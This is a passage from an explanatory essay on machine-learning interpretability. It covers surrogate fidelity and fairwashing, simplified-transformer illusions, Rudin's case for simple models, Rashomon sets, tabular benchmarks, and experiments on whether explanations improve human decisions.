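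Liu and Yang also checked whether the patterns in the models were true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without a planted flaw. Only 11 per cent of these held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Models learn noise as well as real patterns, so a faithful description of a model includes both. When they first removed relationships that didn't hold in the training data, 33 per cent of the rest held among the later patients. A simple statistical search did about as well, at 30 per cent.

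### Who the average leaves out

Fidelity is an average over cases, so it can be much lower for some groups than for others. Suppose a surrogate matches the lender's decisions for 98 per cent of 900 applicants from one group and 70 per cent of 100 applicants from another. Its overall fidelity is about 95 per cent, but an applicant from the smaller group has a 30 per cent chance of getting a wrong account of the decision.

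*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how far the fidelity of additive surrogates and small decision trees for a subgroup differed from the average. The gaps ranged from 0 to 13.5 percentage points. A lender can find these gaps by measuring fidelity separately for each group, but only for the groups it thinks to check.

### Cases unlike the training data

A surrogate may also stop matching the model when the cases change. Take again the population in which half of the applicants have both high debt and a missed payment, and the rest have neither. For these applicants, the formula

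risk = 10 + 10 × (low income) + 50 × (high debt)

gives exactly the lender's scores, so its R² is 1, on fresh applicants as well as old ones. If people with high debt and no missed payments start to apply, the formula gives them 60 or 70, while the lender's model gives them 20 or 30. A lender who relied on the surrogate would expect to refuse all of them, but the model would accept them all.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem in small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They simplified part of each network, as researchers often do to understand how it works, instead of training a separate surrogate. They then compared the simplified version with the original.

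The networks had learned to close brackets correctly, which requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. After "([]", for example, that bracket is "(", so the right closing bracket is ")". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. Friedman and colleagues then compressed the numbers that the second layer uses to find the unmatched bracket, keeping only the directions in which they varied most.

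The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data, even with only four directions. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. With eight directions, it still failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

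Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. A transformer normally weights and combines information from several earlier positions. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer use only the position with the highest weight. The simplified model closely matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. So a simplified model can do worse or better than the original on unfamiliar cases, and tests on familiar cases don't show which.

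Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger networks that had learned to continue computer code written in Java. When they simplified one component at a time, the networks' predictions changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst results came from simplifying a component that helps to repeat a word from earlier in the code. The network then kept its original prediction for 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61 per cent in the other languages. They found no such gap for Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because brackets in real code are easier to guess from nearby text.

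One likely reason for these failures is that simplification keeps what varies most, even though something else may matter more. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's internal activity varied most, they could still recover the easy feature perfectly, but the hard one only at chance. They needed at least four directions to recover the hard feature better than chance.

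These networks were all small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several at once might cause larger failures. Generating unusual cases when fitting a surrogate can help, but someone has to anticipate which ones will occur.

### Surrogates that hide a feature

The formula with a coefficient of 50 for debt is also flawed because it omits missed payments, which the lender's model uses. If the missing feature were race, an auditor who trusted the formula would wrongly conclude that the lender ignored race. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that this can happen even when the surrogate has perfect fidelity, because it can use other features that carry the same information.

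They also tested how people react to such surrogates. Their model used race and gender to predict whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The researchers showed 41 law students either the model's own rules or one of three surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
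| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither race and gender nor criminal history | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means previous jail time and failures to appear in court, which the students had said a model should consider. Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large. The surrogates had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the difference. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore several explanations of the same model, including ones for particular races and genders, only one trusted the model.

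A surrogate can also make a model's decisions look fairer than they are. Suppose a lender's model assesses 500 applicants from each of two groups and refuses 150 from the first and 100 from the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. If a surrogate makes the same decisions except that it accepts 25 of the refused applicants from the first group, it halves the gap but still agrees with the model on 97.5 per cent of applicants.

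Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found such surrogates for real data on income, marketing, reoffending and credit card debt. With several types of model and four measures of unfairness, they obtained surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model. Fidelity was still above 81 per cent for reoffending, 90 per cent for credit card debt, 92 per cent for income and 96 per cent for marketing. Fidelity was similar for people whose data had not been used to make the surrogate, so testing a surrogate on new people may not show that it understates the model's unfairness.

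Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, a single surrogate that looks fair is weak evidence that the model is fair.

### Either inexact or unnecessary

These failures illustrate Rudin's argument that a surrogate is either wrong in some cases or so exact that the lender no longer needs the original model.

An exact surrogate can also be too large to read. A tree that reproduces the lender's decisions needs only three leaves, and the lender might as well use it. But a tree that reproduces the scores needs eight, one for every row of the table, because changing any feature changes the score. With thirty yes/no features that all behaved this way, it would need more than a billion leaves. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a search for the surrogate *g* that minimises

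(unfaithfulness of *g* on the cases of interest) + λ × (complexity of *g*)

where a larger λ favours simplicity. The data can't determine λ, because it depends on how much error the user can accept.

A surrogate with a known limit on its error can be good enough for a particular purpose, and this is the best reply to the dilemma. The linear loan formula's score is never more than 5 points from the model's. If the formula gives an applicant a score below 45, the model's score must be below 50, and the lender will accept the applicant. If the formula gives 55 or more, the model's score must be at least 50, and the lender will refuse. This settles seven of the eight profiles. The exception is an applicant with a low income and a missed payment, who scores exactly 45 on the formula, and the lender can run the model for that profile.

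The same limit is much less useful for Ana's question about clearing her debt. The answer depends on two scores, each of which may be off by up to 5 points, so she can conclude only that her risk would fall by 10 to 30 points.

The limit for the loan formula comes from checking every profile, which is impossible for most models. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) warns that few theoretical guarantees exist that a surrogate tree represents the original model, and advises always reporting the tree's error. A lender can still estimate how often a surrogate is wrong by testing it on a random sample. If it matches the model's decisions for all 300 randomly chosen applicants, the lender can be about 95 per cent confident that it disagrees with the model for fewer than 1 per cent of applicants from the same population. The lender can then use the surrogate to estimate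 next month's refusal rate to within a percentage point, if the population stays the same.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends marking the regions where a surrogate is unreliable because it fits the complex model poorly. *ReasonX* (2026) similarly gives a separate fidelity for each leaf of a surrogate tree, which is the estimated probability that the complex model would make the same prediction there. Ana has better reason to rely on her leaf's rule if its fidelity is 99 per cent than if it is 60 per cent.

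## Simple models: making the prediction itself readable

A lender that uses a readable model doesn't need a surrogate, because the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision. "Refuse anyone who has both high debt and a missed payment" is such a model. It reproduces all eight decisions of the loan formula, and a clerk could apply it from memory. But it discards the risk scores, so it treats Ana, who scores 70, the same as an applicant who scores 60, and it doesn't distinguish among the accepted applicants, whose scores range from 10 to 40. The rule wouldn't work for a lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest or wants to raise the threshold to 65.

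### Three senses of "simple"

People call a model simple if it has few parts, if they can read its parts one at a time, or if they can carry out its computation for a given case. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls readable parts "decomposability" and the ability to step through a whole model "simulatability". A model can be simple in any one of the three senses without the others. For example, Lipton notes that a decision tree can be huge even though each case passes through only a few of its questions.

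| Model | Few parts | Readable parts | Computation by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed components, each computed from 200 facts | yes | no | no |
| A sum of 300 curves, one for each feature | no | yes | no |
| A tree with 1,024 leaves that asks ten questions about the brightness of single pixels | no | no | yes |
| "Refuse if high debt and a missed payment" | yes | yes | yes |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats these properties as nested, so a model people can simulate must also have parts they can explain. The pixel tree is a counterexample unless simulating a model also means understanding it. The loan formula is a mixed case because it is short and easy to calculate, but reading the effect of high debt also requires looking at missed payments.

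### Sparse linear models and point scores

Each weight in a linear model is readable, but a model with hundreds of weights has too many to follow. Developers therefore look for a sparse model, in which most weights are zero. Choosing which features to keep is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. Vidal and Ferry report that one recent exact method handles problems with thousands of cases and up to 100,000 features.

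A point score is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Giving one point for high debt and one for a missed payment, and refusing anyone with two, reproduces the lender's decisions. Doctors have written such scores by hand for decades. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that learns them from data by minimising

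(average logistic loss) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

where the points for each feature must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The logistic loss is high when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened, and λ sets how much each extra feature has to improve the fit. One of the resulting scores predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It has five lines, and the total runs from −1 to 4. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, 1 means 50 per cent and 2 means 73.1 per cent. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model is much easier, but Rudin warns that the result tends to be less accurate.

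### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides the case. A decision tree branches on conditions instead. Most programs that learn either kind of model are greedy, meaning they add whichever condition helps most at that moment, without looking ahead.

Suppose the training data contain one borrower with each of the eight loan profiles, and only the two with both high debt and a missed payment defaulted. Predicting that everyone repays is wrong for 25 per cent of them. Predicting default for everyone with a missed payment is also wrong for 25 per cent, and so is predicting it for everyone with high debt. Neither condition alone reduces the errors, so a greedy program that counted errors would stop before it found the rule that combines them. Practical programs use subtler measures and would find this rule. But even those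 measures fail when the borrowers who default are those with exactly one of two characteristics, because neither characteristic helps by itself.

Optimal methods search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases that the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

If we measure size by the number of conditions, the combined rule gets a score of 2λ and predicting that everybody repays gets 0.25. The combined rule is therefore better when λ is below 0.125.

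CORELS is an algorithm that finds the best rule list without checking every possible one. It works out the best result that any list with a given beginning could achieve, and if it already has a better list, it discards every list with that beginning. On records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. That list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors. But CORELS is practical only with few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

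Studies disagree about whether optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones. Vidal and Ferry cite several in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found greedy trees slightly more accurate on 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. The optimal trees were much smaller, but they took about 100 times as long to train.

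### Additive models

A generalised additive model adds up one curve for each feature, like the additive surrogates described earlier. For a yes/no outcome, a final step turns the sum into a probability. Linear models are the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used program that learns the curves as follows:

1. Start with every curve flat at zero.
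2. Fit small trees that use only the first feature to the model's current errors, and add a fraction of their output to that feature's curve.
3. Do the same for each of the other features, then repeat the whole cycle many times.
4. Find the pairs of features that interact most, and fit a two-way table for each.

Since each tree in the first three steps uses only one feature, thousands of trees combine into one curve per feature. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) cites a finding that small averaged trees of this kind generally work better than other ways of fitting the curves. With a table for debt and missed payments, an EBM could reproduce the loan formula exactly. Ana could then read off the 20 points for having both problems, without anyone having to divide them between the two.

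### What the pneumonia model revealed

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published the model that gave asthma patients a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. It was an additive model with tables for some pairs of features. Researchers had first seen the asthma pattern in the 1990s, when a program learned it as an explicit rule. They decided against a more accurate neural network trained on the same data because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

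The predictions were right for the patients in the data, whom hospitals had treated aggressively. Using the predictions for triage, or deciding whom to treat first, would have been dangerous. As Lipton explains, asthma patients would then have received less aggressive treatment, and the model's low estimate of their risk would have become wrong.

Doctors can correct an additive model by changing the asthma term, but other features may carry the same information. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured how much this matters when the feature is sex. Their EBM used survey answers to identify people who had had a heart attack, and at the chosen threshold it found 89.0 per cent of the men and 75.4 per cent of the women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average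 gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3, and a further adjustment for each sex reduced it to 1.0. But using a different threshold for each sex alone reduced the average gap to 1.3, and a developer could do that without being able to read the model.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for simple models has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Post-hoc explanations of a complex model are wrong in some cases.
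2. High-stakes decisions need explanations that are always true of the model.
3. Simple models are often as accurate as complex ones.
4. Therefore people should make high-stakes decisions with simple models wherever accurate ones exist.

A single counterfactual can be exactly true, but post-hoc explanations that stand in for the whole model, called surrogates, must sometimes be wrong, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how large the errors can be by applying KernelSHAP and LIME to their EBM, whose feature ranking they could read directly. On a scale where 1 means the same order, KernelSHAP's ranking scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed near 0.63, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. Some of this disagreement may not be error, because LIME measures something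 different from the average size of an EBM's terms.

To support the claim about high stakes, Rudin argues that people can't rely on any explanations if a tenth of them are wrong and nobody knows which. Officials also need to combine a score with facts the model doesn't have. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If a loan officer learns that Ana's missed payment was the bank's mistake, the officer can immediately see from the formula that her score should be 30. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

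A patient might still reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that a doctor can explain. The strength of Rudin's argument therefore depends mainly on how much accuracy a simple model loses. It also depends on whether people make better decisions with readable models, which is a separate empirical question.

Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, regulators ban black boxes when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be. People can't read even a simple model if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks people could probably read COMPAS, for example, if its owner published it.

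### Why accurate simple models may exist

Rudin supports the claim about accuracy with an argument about Rashomon sets. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains every model in some class whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error:

{ f in the class : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If many different models are this accurate, the argument goes, at least one of them is probably simple.

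The loan data show why this is more likely when outcomes are noisy, meaning they depend partly on chance. A rule predicts default or repayment for each of the eight profiles, so there are 256 possible rules. Suppose all profiles are equally common, and people default exactly when they have both high debt and a missed payment. The correct rule then makes no errors, and every other rule is wrong for at least 12.5 per cent of borrowers. With a tolerance of 7.5 percentage points, only the correct rule is in the Rashomon set.

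Suppose instead that the loan scores are the true risks, so that 70 per cent of people like Ana default. No rule can avoid errors. The best rule is the same as before, but it is now wrong for 27.5 per cent of borrowers, and 15 of the 256 rules come within 7.5 points of it. One of the 15 has a single condition and predicts default for everyone with a missed payment. It is wrong for 35 per cent of borrowers, 7.5 points more than the best rule. Without noise in the outcomes, the gap would be 25 points.

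*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also describes how developers switch to simpler classes of model when data are noisy, because complicated models fit chance patterns and then do badly on new cases. The simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. According to the paper, Rashomon ratios are often large for data on lending, health care and criminal justice.

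*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that this helps people who train a simple model on real outcomes, but not people who use one to imitate a black box. The one-condition rule is only 7.5 points worse than the best rule at predicting defaults, but it disagrees with the lender's model on 25 per cent of applicants.

A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a simple model, since all its members could be complicated. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) derives a guarantee only "under suitable assumptions". Having many good models also makes individual decisions look arbitrary. The best of the 256 rules and the two others within 2.5 points of it disagree about applicants with a score of 40 or 60. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that list all the nearly optimal trees for a dataset. A lender could use such a list to find the applicants whose decisions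 depend on which tree is chosen.

### How much accuracy simple models lose on tables

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by David Hand, by then more than 15 years old, that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin and others instead entered an additive model that was just as accurate.

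The strongest competitors are now pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained in advance, often on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender would give such a network its past records and a new applicant's details, and the network would return a prediction without further training.

Two tests from autumn 2026 gave very different results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on survey answers from 442,067 people. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who hasn't. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks 99 methods on the 51 datasets of *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead over another method means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset.

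| Method | AUROC, heart attack survey | Elo, TabArena | Share of comparisons won, TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.8405 | 988 | 19% |
| EBM | 0.8430 | 1,254 | 45% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 | 1,400 | 61% |
| TabPFN v2 (pretrained) | 0.8395 | 1,246 | 44% |
| TabICL (pretrained) | 0.8440 | 1,303 | 50% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | – | 1,859 | 92% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | – | 1,957 | 95% |

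The choice of model hardly mattered on the survey. Removing two features that revealed the diagnosis lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

On TabArena, the EBM was about as good as TabPFN v2 and a little behind TabICL, so the two tests agree about the older pretrained models. But the newest pretrained models are far ahead of the EBM. Elo ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98 per cent of datasets, and that CatBoost would beat it on about 70 per cent. Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so some of these differences may be too small to matter. Still, the claim that simple models match complex ones is harder to defend against the models of late 2026 than against those of early 2025. Developers should test both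 simple and complex models on their own data.

The losses tend to be larger when the model predicts a quantity. On a newer benchmark of 142 datasets in the same paper, tuned linear models won 29 per cent of their comparisons when predicting categories and 17 per cent when predicting quantities. Billa and colleagues, who compared only readable models, found a similar contrast on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models and single trees at predicting quantities, but most methods performed about equally well on yes/no outcomes. This may be partly because a decision can be right even if the score behind it is rough, as with the two-condition loan rule. But the methods' results also overlapped when Billa and colleagues evaluated the predicted probabilities.

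A pretrained model can also have a readable last step. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the final layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes. On 55 datasets, this version performed about as well as existing pretrained models. Ana could see which past borrowers determined her score and how much each counted. But the weights come from the earlier layers, so she still couldn't see why the model treated those borrowers as similar to her.

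### Images

A short list of pixels would mean little to a person, so readable image models need to use larger parts of the image. A prototype network compares patches of a new image with patches of training images that it has stored as typical of each class. It might find that a bird's head and throat resemble stored patches of a sparrow's head and throat. For each class, the network adds up the weighted similarities, and it predicts the class with the highest total. Rudin reported that the early prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, but harder to train.

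Hidden layers calculate the similarities, so a person can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it matched them by colour or shape.

A concept network first scores an image for concepts that people have named, such as "striped wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone, often with a linear formula. A user can correct a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. But someone has to label the concepts in the training images, and the scores can carry hidden information, like the Trojan explanations described earlier. For example, a "striped wing" score of 0.83 might also encode something about the background.

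### Text

The simplest readable text model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document. If the newsgroup classifier had been such a model, its developers could have found the large weight on "Posting" without using LIME. But the model may have tens of thousands of weights, one for each word in its vocabulary. It also ignores word order, so "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" would get the same score.

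This can be enough for sorting messages by topic, but not for answering questions or writing text, where no readable model comes close to a large language model. Rudin makes the claim about equal accuracy mainly for tables with meaningful features, and acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters much more for raw data such as pixels and sound.

### Objections

Lipton objects that no family of models is inherently readable. A deep tree or a linear model with thousands of weights can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Developers can limit a model's size, as Billa and colleagues did by allowing trees at most six questions deep. But Vidal and Ferry note that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. If the model has to be large, a person may still need only a small part of it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of 300 conditions, such as "at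 least four past debts that went badly". Rudin points out that the lender can give a refused applicant one condition they met as a complete reason for the refusal. An auditor would still have to read all 300 conditions.

Another problem is that correlated features can make a readable weight misleading. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Suppose vaccination lowers everyone's risk of flu by 4 percentage points, from 16 to 12 per cent for older people and from 6 to 2 per cent for younger people. If the two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of the older people and 20 per cent of the younger people are vaccinated, then 10 per cent of vaccinated people get flu, compared with 8 per cent of unvaccinated people. A model without age gives vaccination a weight of +2, and a model with age gives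 it −4. Each weight correctly describes its model, but a reader of the model without age might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Haufe and colleagues' example with a suppressor variable showed that even a simple model has no clear interpretation without knowledge of how the data arose. They therefore call the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading. This is a good objection to reading weights as facts about the world, but post-hoc explanations have the same limitation and can also be wrong about the model. Haufe and colleagues agree that sparse models at least leave fewer features to investigate.

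Rudin even considers it an advantage that correlated features allow many equally accurate models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But their choice may rule out a surprising pattern that is real, such as the one for asthma.

Finally, the data may not have readable inputs. A curve for an input called "component 4" is no more informative than a weight for it. Developers can often build better features, but this takes time and knowledge of the subject. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The large improvements came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and building new features. The most accurate models were sparse.

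For photographs and free text, another model usually has to produce the readable features. A lender could have a language model answer ten yes/no questions about each applicant's letter, then add up points for the answers. Ana could check the points and dispute a wrong answer, but she couldn't see how the language model had reached it.

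## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Anyone who learns that Ana's missed payment was the bank's mistake can use the loan formula to correct her score. But examining the formula can't show whether loan officers would notice such mistakes. Researchers study questions like this about people with experiments in which some participants get an explanation and others don't.

### What the experiments measure

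Suppose the lender gives its loan officers an explanation with every score. It could then measure at least five outcomes.

- Liking: the officers say that the explanations are clear or that they trust the model.
- Prediction: they can work out what score the model would give another applicant. Researchers call this simulatability.
- Error detection: they notice when a score is wrong.
- Appropriate reliance: they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.
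- Better decisions: they lend to more people who repay and fewer who default.

Other lists are possible. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures from 100 user studies into six groups.

Success on one outcome doesn't imply success on another. An officer who has memorised the formula can predict every score and still miss a typing error in a payment record. Greater reliance on the model doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Suppose the model is right about 80 applicants in 100. Without explanations, the officers follow it in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and overrule it in 50 per cent of the cases where it is wrong, so they make 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions. With explanations, those figures change to 95 per cent and 30 per cent, so the officers rely on the model more but still make 76 + 6 = 82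 correct decisions.

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation for explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal substitute for quality, such as the length of a rule or a deletion test. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as guessing a model's output. Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do their real work, such as diagnosing patients. The simpler levels rest on assumptions that only the more demanding ones can test. A deletion test can't show that anyone understands an explanation, and a person who can guess a model's output may still not know whether it is correct.

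To save money, some researchers now have language models do the guessing instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can guess correctly without using the explanation, in which case its success is not evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the best current estimate. This meta-analysis combines the results of experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases that had a right answer. People who received an AI system's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received predictions without explanations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If the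 standard deviation of officers' accuracy were 10 percentage points, this advantage would be less than one point.

Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. However, the small average doesn't seem to come from widely conflicting results. When Haag removed five unusual results from the 68, the average hardly changed, and most of the variation between studies that chance couldn't explain disappeared.

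Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover a much larger literature on generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

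Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't contradict Haag's result, because their study didn't compare each system with the same system without explanations, and systems that give explanations may be better in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so they may have missed errors.

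Trials give mixed results. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 lay people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with predictions, or with predictions and explanations. The explanations improved performance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. Lay people may have more to learn from an explanation than neurosurgeons, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

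*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. This count weights small and large studies equally, but like the meta-analysis, it suggests that a benefit is far from certain.

### Understanding a model without using it better

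An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help in some cases and hurt in others. Several earlier experiments measured outcomes that can distinguish between these possibilities.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped 32 students predict a network's outputs. The students, who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, predicted outputs for film reviews or for records of people's incomes, before and after seeing explanations. In one test they predicted outputs for new cases. In another they saw a case and its output, then predicted the output for an altered version. The researchers balanced the cases so that students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

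LIME improved accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, and explanations based on prototypes improved it by almost 10 points on the altered cases. No other method clearly helped, including a combination of four kinds of explanation. Two of the 20 comparisons in the two main results tables were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. The results are therefore weak evidence that these two methods work or that the others don't.

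The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. On the income records, they gave prototypes the lowest average rating of the five methods. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, which is a reason not to judge explanations by whether people say they like them.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated New York apartment prices using a linear model. In the main design, the model had either two or eight features, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

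People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have helped both groups, because its estimates for ordinary apartments were more accurate than theirs.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices one-tenth as high. This counts against the assumption that loan officers will catch more of a model's errors if they can read the model. However, the participants were not property experts, and the experiments tested only one kind of model.

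### Relying on a model that is wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the people it assisted, so the team could improve simply by following the AI more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with AI help 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent.

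They therefore recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the US law school admission test. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Highlighting the words that LIME ranked highest gave 88 per cent, not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve on confidence scores in the other two tasks either.

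The overall figure combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest this may have made participants sceptical.

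Over-reliance matters more when the errors could harm patients. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a systematically biased one. Half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

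Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from this figure in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps shown to participants openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which might have alerted them to the bias. However, the maps reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave the participants less accurate than they were without AI.

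### What has changed since

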